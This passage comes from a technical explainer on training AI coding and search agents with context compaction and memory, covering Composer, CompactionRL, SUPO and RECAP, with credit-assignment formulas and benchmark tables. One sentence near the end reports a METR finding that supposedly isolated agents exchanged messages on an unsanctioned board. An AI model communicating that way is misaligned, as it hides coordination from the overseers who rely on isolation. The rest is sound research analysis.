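2. The software that runs the agent adds a request for a summary of the work so far.
3. The model writes the summary, using the same weights that choose its commands.
4. The software builds a new context from the bug description, the summary and sometimes the last few turns, and drops everything else.
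5. The agent continues in the same sandbox, where its edited files and running programs are as it left them.
6. These steps repeat whenever the context fills up again. Once the agent submits, the trainer runs the tests and gives the whole rollout one reward.

An episode therefore continues past the end of a window, which brings no terminal state, reward or reset. Information passes to the next window through the summary and the sandbox, and the final reward counts towards the actions in every window. Training thus rewards the model for optimizing across the whole chain of windows, up to the submission. The trainer then deletes the sandbox and the summaries, so nothing in them reaches the next rollout.

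The summary serves the same purpose as RL²'s hidden state but is trained differently. In RL², gradients from a later action flow back through the hidden state to the computation that stored the information. Gradients can't flow back through sampled text, so the trainer treats the summary as another action and makes its tokens more or less likely depending on the reward that follows. If the trainer leaves the summary's tokens out of the update, the model can still learn to work from summaries, but it gets no direct training in writing them.

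Investigating early improves an agent's chance of success only if the summaries preserve enough of what it finds. Suppose a repair takes two windows. An agent that starts editing at once succeeds half the time. An agent that spends the first window tracing the bug succeeds 80% of the time if the summary preserves its findings and 30% of the time if it loses them. If the summary preserves them with probability p, tracing succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5p, so the shared reward favours tracing only if p is above 0.4. Norman and Clune identified the same kind of threshold for exploration in RL². Edits are less at risk than findings because they stay in the sandbox, as do any notes the agent has saved to a file.

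### Composer

Composer is the coding model of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cassano and Rush describe in *Training Composer for longer horizons* how the company trains it with compaction, which they call self-summarization. When the context reaches a fixed length, the software inserts a request for a summary. The model gets some scratch space to work out what to keep, and then writes the summary. The new context also includes the state of the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. If compactions are limited, that number helps the model judge how much room it has left, as the count of remaining episodes does for AdA.

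According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026), the trainer uses the final reward for every token the model produced in the chain, so the summaries get the same reward as the commands. Cursor runs a group of rollouts on each problem, so a token's credit depends on how its rollout compares with the others.

Suppose two of four rollouts pass, so every token in the passing rollouts has an advantage of +0.5. In one passing rollout, a summary dropped a file path, and the agent spent twenty turns finding the file again. Training still reinforces that summary. Across many groups, summaries that lose file paths should appear more often in failing rollouts, so the average update discourages them, but the signal about any single summary is noisy. *RECAP* (2026) makes this criticism of final rewards and adds a separate signal for each compaction.

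Besides pass or fail, Composer's reward includes rewards for things like coding style and a length penalty that grows with a rollout's tokens, tool calls and turns. The twenty wasted turns would therefore lower the reward a little even when the patch passes. The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra turn lowers the reward more in a short rollout than in a long one.

Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with a carefully tuned compaction prompt on hard software tasks from CursorBench, the company's internal benchmark. The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long and produced condensed contexts of more than 5,000 tokens on average. Composer's own prompt does little more than ask for a summary of the conversation, and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. The company reports that self-summarization halves the error from compaction, which presumably means the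 drop in performance that compaction causes. The result held whether compaction began at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the benchmark is private.

They also published one of the summaries, which an early version of the model wrote while trying to make the video game *Doom* run on a small emulator, a program that imitates another kind of processor. The model succeeded after 170 turns, and at one point it condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The summary lists the goal, the files the model had written, the errors it had already fixed and their causes, and the location of each important file. It includes the detail that the emulator numbers its system calls in an unusual way, so the standard code library does not work, and a warning that one of the model's own changes to the emulator could hide bugs.

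The summary's section on unfinished work is headed "What's still broken / to do for the next assistant". The next assistant is the same model, with the same instructions, later in the same rollout. Whatever the summary calls its reader, it earns credit because the reader's success counts towards the same reward. In standard training, a notes file left for whoever works on the repository next earns no such credit, so the incentives could be quite different even when the wording is similar.

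### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's earlier *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduces a coding model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". In use, the model compacts its session each time it approaches the context limit, until the task is complete. OpenAI has seen it work on a task for more than 24 hours.

Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains how this training worked. The phrase could describe a final reward shared by all windows, as in Composer, but it could equally describe training the model to continue from summaries without rewarding it for writing them, or training it to imitate example sessions. The phrase alone therefore doesn't establish whether the reward for actions in one window depended on what happened in later windows.

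The system card includes some evidence on how much compaction helped. OpenAI credits compaction with much of the model's improvement on cybersecurity tests, in which it allowed the model up to ten context windows. Outside testers saw smaller effects. In the time available, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did not find the model significantly better with compaction than with its usual set-up. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found a slight improvement overall and worse results in some settings.

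### CompactionRL

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes its training method in enough detail to trace how credit is assigned. The team overlaps with that of Hou and colleagues and uses the same single-rollout method with a critic. The main experiments use GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with a context window of 80,000 tokens.

Compaction starts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, and a rollout can compact up to three times, so it can span up to four windows. The model is prompted to write a summary under nine headings, including files examined or changed, errors and how the agent dealt with them, pending tasks and a possible next step. The summary should be written so that "the next model can continue without reading any external files". The last two turns carry over word for word, and a command always stays with its output.

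Li and colleagues first measured how much the summaries matter. They had a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, do all the repair work and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of the tasks with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B. The choice of summarizer therefore changed the solve rate by up to 6.5 percentage points.

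They considered scoring the summaries directly but decided against it, because a hand-designed score might not reflect which details turn out to be useful. Instead, every segment of a rollout gets the final reward. A rollout with three compactions has seven segments: four stretches of work and three summaries.

The segments differ greatly in length. If the trainer averaged the update over segments, a 1,000-token summary would count as much as a 20,000-token stretch of work, so each token in the summary would have 20 times the weight. A rollout with seven segments would also count seven times as much as one that never compacted. Li and colleagues therefore average over tokens, so every token the model generated has the same weight.

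### Credit for early windows

The other problem is how far away the reward appears to be. With a critic, a token's advantage is a sum of later changes in the forecast, in which distant changes count less:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here δ is the change in the forecast from one token to the next, plus any reward received. To process the segments in parallel, the trainer computes this sum for each segment separately and places the final reward at the end of each one. A command in the first window then gets credit as if the tests had run at the end of that window, even if the agent worked through three more windows before they ran.

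Li and colleagues correct for this by counting the tokens N that the model generated in all later segments and multiplying the segment's own result by a factor:

$$\hat{A} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N} A^{\text{segment}}$$

They set γ to 1 and use the same λ as Hou and colleagues, 1 − 1/(1.5 l), where l is the response length. With a length of 20,000 tokens, λ is 1 − 1/30,000. For a segment followed by 40,000 more tokens, the factor is

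$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{30{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000} \approx e^{-4/3} \approx 0.26$$

and for a segment followed by 20,000 it is about 0.51. The last segment has a factor of 1. In this example, l is the length of one segment. If it were the length of the whole rollout, 60,000 tokens, the factor for the first segment would be about 0.64. Either way, the correction is noticeable in ordinary rollouts. Li and colleagues' training generated 442 million tokens in 11,092 rollouts, an average of about 40,000 per rollout.

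The factor is always positive, so it shrinks an update but keeps its sign. A first-window command's advantage of +0.5 becomes +0.13, and −0.5 becomes −0.13. Training still reinforces early commands when the rollout does better than forecast, but less strongly. Because γ is 1, a success in the fourth window counts as much as one in the first, whereas LaMer's cross-episode discount makes later successes count less.

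The correction is only an approximation, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose that at the end of the first window the agent finds the faulty line, which raises the critic's forecast from 0.4 to 0.7, and that 40,000 tokens of work follow. The advantage of the discovery depends on how the trainer computes it:

| Outcome of the rollout | Segment on its own | With the correction | Exact sum over the whole rollout |
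|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | +0.60 | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Fails | −0.40 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Average, if 70% pass | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.30 |

The exact sum credits the discovery even when the rollout fails, because the immediate rise in the forecast counts in full, while the later failure is weighted by about a quarter. The corrected version shrinks both equally, so a discovery in a failed rollout still gets a negative update. On average, all three reinforce the discovery. The exact sum would also compare the forecast at the end of a summary with the forecast from the rebuilt context. If the critic's forecast fell because the new context lacked a needed file path, the summary would lose credit at once. Li and colleagues chose the approximation because the exact sum has to pass results from later segments back to earlier ones, so the segments can't be processed in parallel.

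The factor also depends on how long the rollout continues, which can skew the average update. Suppose an opening move raises the chance of success from the forecast 50% to 60%. If successes take 40,000 more tokens and failures end after 10,000, the average update is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.26 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.72, or about −0.06. Training would then discourage a good move, even though every success gives a positive update and every failure a negative one. If failing rollouts run longer than successful ones, as they do when an agent gets stuck, the bias is reversed.

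### SUPO: one advantage for all windows

An earlier method, SUPO (summarization augmented policy optimization), gives every window the same credit, regardless of its distance from the final reward. *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of the expected reward splits into one term per window, each multiplied by the same final reward. A trainer can therefore treat each window as an ordinary rollout that begins with a summary.

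SUPO uses no critic and instead compares the rewards of eight rollouts on each task, as GRPO does. If three of the eight pass, every token in a passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29, whether it belongs to a command in the first window, a summary or the final answer. *Self-Credit* (2026) therefore lists SUPO as a uniform-credit method. In *ECHO* (2026), the model picks earlier turns to copy into the next window instead of writing a summary, so the trainer can give credit to those turns.

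Lu and colleagues got better results from comparing whole rollouts than from comparing windows, where a rollout with three windows enters the average three times. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, comparing whole rollouts scored 53.0% and comparing windows scored 49.0%. Comparing windows can reduce the credit for long successful rollouts, because their extra windows raise the average they are compared against. If the three passing rollouts had three windows each and the failing ones had one, the mean would rise from 0.375 to about 0.64, and the advantage of a pass would fall to about +0.75.

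SUPO excludes a rollout from the update if it reaches the limit on steps or summaries without giving an answer. Lu and colleagues argue that penalizing such rollouts would also penalize the good summaries in them and could discourage summarizing. When they included these rollouts, the score fell to 44.0%, and the model made about 11 tool calls per question instead of 19. In small-scale tests, Cursor saw no benefit from excluding overlong rollouts, so it keeps them, noting that self-summarization makes them rarer anyway. Both choices may be reasonable, since SUPO allowed only two summaries per search question and a tight limit produces more unfinished rollouts.

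When the context passes the threshold, SUPO drops the most recent command and its output before asking for the summary, so that a long output doesn't overflow the window. In a search task, the agent would at most have to repeat a query. But in a repository, the dropped command may have edited a file, and the edit would remain in the sandbox with no record in the summary.

Training with compaction let the model do much more work per task. On BrowseComp-Plus, a model trained with GRPO in a single window of 64,000 tokens scored 39.0%, and one trained with SUPO in up to three such windows scored 53.0%. SUPO reached 60.0% when allowed more summaries at test time than in training. In a synthetic function-calling environment, eight windows of 4,000 tokens did slightly better than one of 32,000 (47.7% against 44.5%), so the gain there did not come from more total space. In *Beyond the Context Window*,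 a conference poster on the same method, Lu and colleagues also report scores on SWE-bench Verified of 48.0% for GRPO and 55.0% for SUPO.

### Results on coding tasks

Li and colleagues compared the variants on GLM-4.5-Air. Every model in the table could compact up to three times during the test. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and the figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
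|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Single windows, no compaction in training | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| SUPO | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL, summaries left untrained | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL without the correction | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| CompactionRL without averaging over tokens | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |

The SWE-bench figures come from 200 randomly chosen tasks out of the 500, so one point is two tasks. Training the summaries added 1.9 points, or about four tasks, while the scores of the variant without summary training varied by about 2.4 points between test runs. On Terminal-Bench, training the summaries added 4.5 points. With the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, it added 1.5 points on SWE-bench and 7.8 on Terminal-Bench. Scores rose in all four comparisons, which is better evidence than any one of them. Li and colleagues also repeated the training with two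 random seeds and report similar performance.

The correction for distance adds 3.4 points on SWE-bench, and averaging over tokens adds 6.4, nearly the whole gain over the untrained model. It is not obvious why the correction helps, because in the example with the faulty line, a segment's own result already points the right way on average without it. A plausible reason is that the correction reduces noise. The final reward depends on tens of thousands of later tokens, and shrinking the early updates limits how much that variation affects them.

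SUPO scores 4.6 points below CompactionRL, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uniform credit. The two methods also differ in whether they use a group of rollouts or a critic, and Li and colleagues ran the SUPO version themselves. Their table is evidence that CompactionRL as a whole works better on this model and these tasks.

Training in single windows doesn't reliably prepare a model for compaction. Such training raised the single-window score of the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to 52.5% on the SWE-bench tasks. With compaction, however, the trained model solved only 48.2%, compared with 50.5% for the untrained model.

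CompactionRL has the opposite limitation, because its gains carry over to a single context window in some cases but not reliably. With compaction switched off, the trained GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1% of SWE-bench tasks in one window of 80,000 tokens, barely more than the untrained model's 57.8%. In one window of 160,000 tokens, it solved 61.8%, fewer than the 64.0% solved by a model trained with windows of that size. On Terminal-Bench, however, it beat that model in the longer window, by 24.2% to 22.1%. With compaction switched on, it solved 66.4% of SWE-bench tasks, about five tasks more than the other model solved in a single 160,000-token window.

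Li and colleagues report that CompactionRL was used to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, but their published experiments cover only the two smaller models. GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens of context, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, so few rollouts would have needed compaction unless training used much smaller windows.

### What the trained summaries contain

During CompactionRL training, the summaries of GLM-4.5-Air grew steadily longer and more detailed. When the trainer left the summaries out of the update, they grew shorter. This fits the incentives, because a detail that helps the model in the next window raises the reward, but the tokens that supplied it are reinforced only when the summaries are trained. The shrinking summaries may instead be a side effect of general changes in the model, since its reasoning per turn also became shorter in that version.

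Composer's summaries, at about 1,000 tokens, seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' result. But Cassano and Rush compared them with the output of a long, detailed prompt, while Li and colleagues followed one model's summaries during training. Composer's reward also includes a length penalty. The two results are compatible if training moves summaries towards whatever length gets the most reward in a given set-up, though neither team tested this.

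Li and colleagues had another language model score the quality of summaries from 79 of the 200 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. CompactionRL averaged 3.52, against 3.30 for the model trained in single windows, and the confidence interval for the difference only just excludes zero. The score for recording the task's requirements accurately improved most, from 3.67 to 4.00, while the score for recording past failures rose only from 3.38 to 3.48. On tasks where both models had to compact, CompactionRL solved 38.1% and the other model 28.6%, which would match eight and six tasks out of 21.

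Recording failures matters because an agent can waste an entire window on a problem it has already solved. In one comparison, the model trained in single windows described an old database failure in its summary as the current state of the tests, although a later test run had succeeded. In the next window, the agent kept debugging the old problem and failed the task. CompactionRL's summary recorded which attempts to write a file had failed, how they had corrupted the source code and why the task was still incomplete. The agent then restored the file, made the required change and verified it.

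## RECAP: rewarding a summary for preserving behaviour

In training like Composer's, a summary that loses an important file path still earns credit if the rollout passes. Yulun Jiang, Maria Brbić and Michael Moor, who also worked on LaMer, address this problem in *RECAP*. They keep the final reward and add a second signal based on how much each summary changes the model's behaviour in the next window.

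The final reward gives little information about any one summary. Suppose rollouts pass 55% of the time after a summary that keeps the path and 45% of the time after one that drops it. By a rough calculation, the trainer would need about 200 rollouts of each kind before the gap in pass rates was twice its standard error, but a group in these experiments has eight rollouts.

A trainer could instead score summaries directly. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deducts 0.2 for a summary written when there was no information to summarize, and adds 0.2 for a summary used in a successful rollout. The bonus still depends on the final result, so it has much the same noise. Jiang, Brbić and Moor avoid hand-picked criteria by assuming that a good summary leaves the model acting as it would have with the full history.

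### Comparing the model with itself

After a compaction, the trainer still has the text that the summary replaced, so it can run the same model on both the compressed and complete versions of the past, each followed by everything that has happened since the compaction. At every token the agent generates, the model produces a set of next-token probabilities for each version.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets are. If p is the model's distribution with the summary and q its distribution with the full history, the divergence is

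$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as p puts more probability on tokens that q makes unlikely. Suppose the agent can either open the faulty file or search for it, and treat each choice as a single token. With the full history, the model opens the file with probability 0.9. If the summary keeps the file's path, the probability is 0.85 and the divergence is about 0.01. If the summary drops the path, the probability falls to 0.2 and the divergence is about 1.36.

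The behaviour distortion D of a summary is the expected sum of these divergences over the tokens that the agent generates afterwards:

$$D_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde h_t, s_k) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, s_k)\big)\right]$$

Here h is the full context before the compaction, h̃ is the compressed context, and s is everything from the compaction up to token k. The sum stops at the next compaction or at the end of the rollout. The complete objective is the expected task reward minus λD, where λ sets the weight of D.

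The comparison needs no extra rollouts, and Jiang, Brbić and Moor report that training takes about as long as without it. However, the model has to read the old and new windows together, which can approach 64,000 tokens when the working limit is 32,000. The method therefore seems to require a model that can read about twice the agent's working limit.

### One signal for the summary, one for the actions

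The added term changes the weights in two ways. First, every token of a summary gets the same extra reward, −D, which the trainer estimates from the single continuation that followed the summary. The trainer then subtracts the average extra reward of the other rollouts on the same task at the same-numbered compaction, so a summary earns positive credit if it changed the model's behaviour less than the other rollouts' summaries did on average.

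Second, each token the agent generates after the summary gets its own advantage:

$$A_k = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_t, s_k)}{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid \tilde h_t, s_k)}$$

Training makes a token more likely if the model would have given it a higher probability with the full history, and less likely otherwise. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a better-informed copy of a model acts as its teacher. In other uses that *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) describes, the teacher is given error messages, failing tests or a reference solution. Here the teacher's only extra information is the text that the summary replaced.

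In the example with the dropped path, opening the file has an advantage of log(0.9/0.2), about +1.5, and searching for it has log(0.1/0.8), about −2.1. But an agent without the path is right to search. The full-history copy gives searching a low probability because its context includes the path. The second signal therefore discourages a sensible response to a bad summary, and only the task reward can correct this. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from another group that better-informed teachers suppressed exploratory tokens at uncertain steps.

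Shao and colleagues had already used the same divergence as a training loss. In their experiment, training collapsed at step 173 without this loss and stayed stable with it. In RECAP, the divergence also serves as a reward for the summary that caused it.

### How far each signal reaches

Jiang, Brbić and Moor don't put it in these terms, but it follows from their formulas that a summary is subject to two horizons at once:

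| Tokens | Consequences counted by the task reward | Consequences counted by the added signal |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Whole rollout, to the final answer or submission | Behaviour until the next compaction or the end |
| Action after a compaction | Whole rollout | That token only |
| Action before the first compaction | Whole rollout | None |

Actions have the shortest horizon. The exact gradient includes a term for an action's effect on the divergence later in the same window, but the method omits it. Jiang, Brbić and Moor note that this amounts to a discount factor of zero. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post on training with a separate teacher model, uses the same simplification and reports that higher discounts did not improve performance.

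In the example, searching for the file puts the path back into the context, and the model then behaves much as it would with the full history. The exact gradient would credit the search for that improvement, but the simplified one includes only the −2.1 at the moment of the search.

The summary's shorter horizon matters in rollouts with several compactions. Suppose the agent learns in its first window that the tests need a special option, but doesn't run them until the third. If the first summary leaves out the option, the agent's behaviour in the second window hardly changes, so the added signal barely penalizes the omission. If the missing option then makes the task fail in the third window, only the task reward penalizes the first summary.

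The appendix confirms that later distortion does not affect the training signal for earlier summaries. It also defines "full history" after the first compaction as the agent's working context just before the next one, which already begins with the previous summary. The second summary is therefore compared with a context that already lacks the option, so the added signal does not penalize leaving it out again. The signal can detect a loss only in the window right after it happens.

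### Full-history behaviour as the standard

The divergence cannot be negative, so a summary scores best on the added signal when it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The signal therefore can't reward a summary for making the agent act better than it would with the full history. Suppose the agent is stuck and, with the full history, would repeat a failing command with probability 0.9. A summary stating that the approach has failed reduces this to 0.1. The divergence is about 1.76, a larger penalty than for losing the file path. Only the task reward can favour the better summary.

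This case is realistic, because the LaMer model did better with its reflections alone than with both its reflections and the full record. But for the model in RECAP, the full history is usually a good standard. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 49.2% of the test questions on BrowseComp-Plus with a 128,000-token window and 40.7% with compaction at 32,000 tokens.

*MaxIM* (2026) describes the loss from compression by comparing the best return an agent could achieve with the full history and with the summary. By that standard, a summary that leads the agent to a different but equally good next step loses nothing, while RECAP would penalize it for the change. But the best achievable return is hard to estimate, and a trainer can compute RECAP's divergence directly from the model's probabilities.

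How well such probability comparisons predict success depends on the setting. Nguyen and colleagues tested a related score on competition mathematics, where the better-informed copy had a written explanation of the solution. The score distinguished correct from incorrect solutions no better than chance, and all five versions of training with it reached between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for training on the outcome alone. On biology questions, where the extra information was the correct answer, the score distinguished right from wrong answers well, and training with it improved results. In both cases the better-informed copy had information that the agent never had, so the findings don't transfer directly to RECAP. They do suggest checking whether rollouts with low distortion succeed more often, but Jiang, Brbić and Moor evaluate their signals by final accuracy instead.

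### Results against task reward alone

The experiments used the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with extended reasoning switched off. The agent had a working limit of 32,000 tokens and could compact up to three times. Jiang, Brbić and Moor trained it on 300 search questions from BrowseComp-Plus and tested it on 150 others. For coding, they trained it on 300 separate repair tasks and tested it on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The baseline had the same tasks and compaction rules but was trained on only the final reward, with a group comparison like SUPO's. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over four test runs.

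| Training | Window | Compaction | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 | No | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Task reward | 128,000 | No | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| None | 32,000 | Yes | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Task reward | 32,000 | Yes | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP | 32,000 | Yes | 62.8 | 51.1 |

RECAP gained 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, about seven questions, and 4.3 points on SWE-bench, about 21 tasks. On the search questions it came within a point of the model trained with four times the window. It also made fewer tool calls, averaging 19.9 per question instead of 23.4 and 145.6 per repair instead of 158.9. Jiang, Brbić and Moor suggest that this is because the agent repeats less work after a compaction. The penalty on unnecessary searches may also reduce the number of calls, which is an improvement only if the searches it prevents are in fact unnecessary.

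The trained models were also tested with other window sizes and a fixed total of 128,000 tokens. With 16,000-token windows, an agent can use eight windows and compact up to seven times, more than twice the training maximum. RECAP scored 60 to 63% on BrowseComp-Plus with windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and its lead over the baselines was particularly large at 16,000. Because the model had trained only with 32,000-token windows, the experiment shows that what it learned carries over to more frequent compaction, but not what training at 16,000 would achieve.

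### Which signal helps

Jiang, Brbić and Moor also trained the model with each added signal on its own:

| Added signal | BrowseComp-Plus, % solved | Tokens per summary | SWE-bench Verified, % solved | Tokens per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 1,146 | 46.8 | 966 |
| Summary only | 56.7 | 1,788 | 47.9 | 917 |
| Actions only | 60.3 | 468 | 47.1 | 557 |
| Both | 62.8 | 709 | 51.1 | 1,003 |

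Only the summary signal addresses the original problem of credit, but on its own it lowered the score on search questions and raised the score on repairs by just 1.1 points. It also made summaries for search questions much longer. The extra reward has no length penalty, and a summary can preserve behaviour simply by copying more of the history. *SUMONE* (2026), which rewards a summary for allowing a model to reconstruct hidden parts of the history, includes a length penalty for this reason.

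Using both signals together produced a far larger gain than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because the action signal trains the agent to use a summary as it would use the full history. Any remaining divergence is then more likely to be caused by the summary, so the summary's reward is less noisy.

Chance differences between training runs are another possibility. The four test runs measure the variation in evaluating one trained model, not the variation between models trained the same way. The results for different values of λ suggest that the second kind is considerable:

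| λ | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| 0.03 | 60.0 | 51.1 |
| 0.1 | 62.8 | 46.3 |
| 0.3 | 62.3 | 46.5 |
| 1.0 | 62.3 | 49.8 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, all four weights beat the baseline. On SWE-bench, two fell slightly below it, and the scores follow no clear pattern. Jiang, Brbić and Moor chose the weight for each environment using 100 separate validation problems, not test scores, but on SWE-bench the chosen weight solved only one more validation problem than the runner-up. The average gain over the four weights is 3.7 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 1.6 on SWE-bench, which is probably a fairer estimate of what the method adds.

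The formula for D sums the divergence over tokens, but the published pseudocode averages it and also divides each action's advantage by the number of tokens in the continuation. With 5,000 tokens and λ at 0.1, the −2.1 for an unnecessary search shrinks to about −0.00004, while a typical task advantage has a magnitude of about 1. It seems unlikely that such a small term could more than halve the length of the summaries. The pseudocode may leave out a scaling step, or part of the measured effect may be chance.

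### One small model

These results all come from a single four-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task. Jiang, Brbić and Moor leave larger models, other domains and longer rollouts to future work. A stronger model may write good summaries from the start and so gain less from RECAP's training. It may also make better use of a long history, which would make full-history behaviour a better standard.

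The baseline also lacks a critic like CompactionRL's, which can assign different credit to different summaries in the same rollout. Jiang, Brbić and Moor suggest combining their signals with such a critic but did not test the combination.

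## Scratch files and memory stores

Compaction leaves an agent with a short text in place of its history. An agent can also keep information outside its context altogether, in a file or database that it opens when needed. To a user, all such memories look much the same, because the agent writes something down and finds it again later. But four arrangements that look alike in use give a model different incentives in training:

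- a scratch file that the trainer deletes with the sandbox
- a store that holds text moved out of the context during one rollout
- a store that the trainer keeps over a chain of tasks, crediting later rewards to earlier writing
- a store that exists only in deployment, with no training across sessions (a session is one conversation or task with its own context)

| Question | Scratch file | Store for one rollout | Store over a chain of tasks | Store in deployment only |
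|---|---|---|---|---|
| What passes on? | The file, to later turns and windows | Archived text, to later windows | Notes or skills, to later tasks | Notes, to later sessions |
| Which later rewards count towards the writing? | The rollout's own | The rollout's own | Those of later tasks in the chain | None |
| What does the trainer reset? | Context and sandbox after each rollout | Context, sandbox and store after each rollout | Context after each task, store after each chain | Nothing, because training is over |
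| Across what span does training reward optimizing? | One rollout | One rollout | The whole chain | No span that includes a later session |

Only a memory store kept across a chain of tasks creates a multi-episode trial like those in RL², with text replacing the hidden state. The tasks in a chain are usually similar but not identical, so the agent can carry over only what they share, such as how a set of apps works.

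### What a note is worth

Suppose a coding agent works on the same project in two sessions. In the first, it can write a note on how to run the tests. Writing the note takes up turns, which lowers the chance of success in that session by 0.02. In the second session, the note raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7.

The note is worth −0.02 if training credits it only with the reward from its own session, and −0.02 + 0.20 = +0.18 if training credits it with the reward from both sessions. With a cross-session discount factor of 0.6, it is worth −0.02 + 0.12 = +0.10. Writing the note stops being worthwhile only if the discount factor is below 0.1.

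The agent also has to open the note. If it does so with probability q, the undiscounted value is 0.2q − 0.02, which is positive only if q is above 0.1. This threshold is much lower than in the two-arm bandit, where the agent had to act on its discovery most of the time, because writing a note reduces reward so little.

The small loss from writing a note is also hard to detect. By the same rough calculation as for summaries, a trainer would need about 5,000 rollouts with the note and 5,000 without it before a loss of 0.02 was twice its standard error. The habit of writing notes can therefore survive a lot of single-session training, so the habit is weak evidence that training ever rewarded the model across sessions.

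A note must also benefit only the rollout that wrote it, because comparing rollouts within a group discourages help that raises the whole group's mean. Systems that use group comparisons to train memory across tasks therefore give each rollout its own store.

### Ordinary files in the sandbox

A scratch file can be valuable within a single rollout, especially after a new context window replaces the old one. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose only memory aid was a shell and a folder that lasts for one episode. Whenever the context fills up, the agent must write a short continuation file that it can read in the next window. Any other notes are voluntary. The training algorithm passes later rewards back to every token the agent generated, including those it wrote to files.

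A 4-billion-parameter model trained on online shopping, software repair, research questions and the development of machine-learning models solved 54.4% of the test tasks on average. The same base model trained with CompactionRL's summaries solved 48.0%. The difference was largest in machine-learning development (38.3% against 24.2%), and there was none in shopping.

With plain files, the share of episodes in which the agent voluntarily stored, retrieved and used information rose from 8.0% to 20.9% during training. A version with six dedicated memory tools called them in only 53 of 261,941 responses and never completed that sequence. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model's earlier training on code, which made shell commands more familiar than the memory tools. To check this, they measured how probable each kind of action was under the base model, and file commands were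 more probable for every purpose they tested.

Luo and colleagues' shopping tasks are a borderline case. Each has six sessions of linked purchases, and the environment clears the transcript between sessions, so the agent knows the customer's earlier requirements only if it saved them. All six sessions form one episode with one return, so a note from the first session can earn credit from the sixth, although to a user this would look like memory across sessions. The tasks therefore reward the same behaviour as training with a store kept over a chain of tasks, even though the file disappears with the sandbox. The success rate rose from 11.6% before training to 97.1% after.

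Whether a file or message stays within the run that created it depends on the infrastructure. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a METR report on an OpenAI evaluation, describes supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board. These exchanges are not evidence of what training rewarded.

### Memex: an archive for one rollout

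*Memex(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a way to shorten its context without losing the details a summary would omit. The agent moves material into an external database under labels it chooses, and keeps a short summary and a list of the labels in its context. When it needs the original text, it requests a label, and the software puts the archived text back into the context.

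In one example, the agent is fixing a bug in how a mathematics library handles physical units. After six commands, its context holds about 5,400 tokens of reasoning and output. The agent archives the directory listing, the search results, the location of the faulty function, two code excerpts and a script that reproduces the bug. It then continues from a summary of about 300 tokens. If it later needs the exact lines of code, it can retrieve them without searching the repository again.

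The database is empty at the start of every rollout, and the trainer credits the rollout's reward to all of its segments equally. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - P_{\text{context}} - P_{\text{redundancy}} - P_{\text{format}}$$

Each penalty lies between 0 and 1. The first grows with the number of tokens by which the context exceeds 8,000. The second is the share of tool calls that repeat an earlier call when nothing has changed in between, and the third is the share of malformed calls. An agent that solves the task but makes 10 redundant calls out of 50, with no other penalties, would receive a reward of 0.8. The repetition penalty encourages the model to retrieve earlier results instead of repeating calls, even in rollouts that fail, so the model can learn to use the archive before it can solve many tasks.

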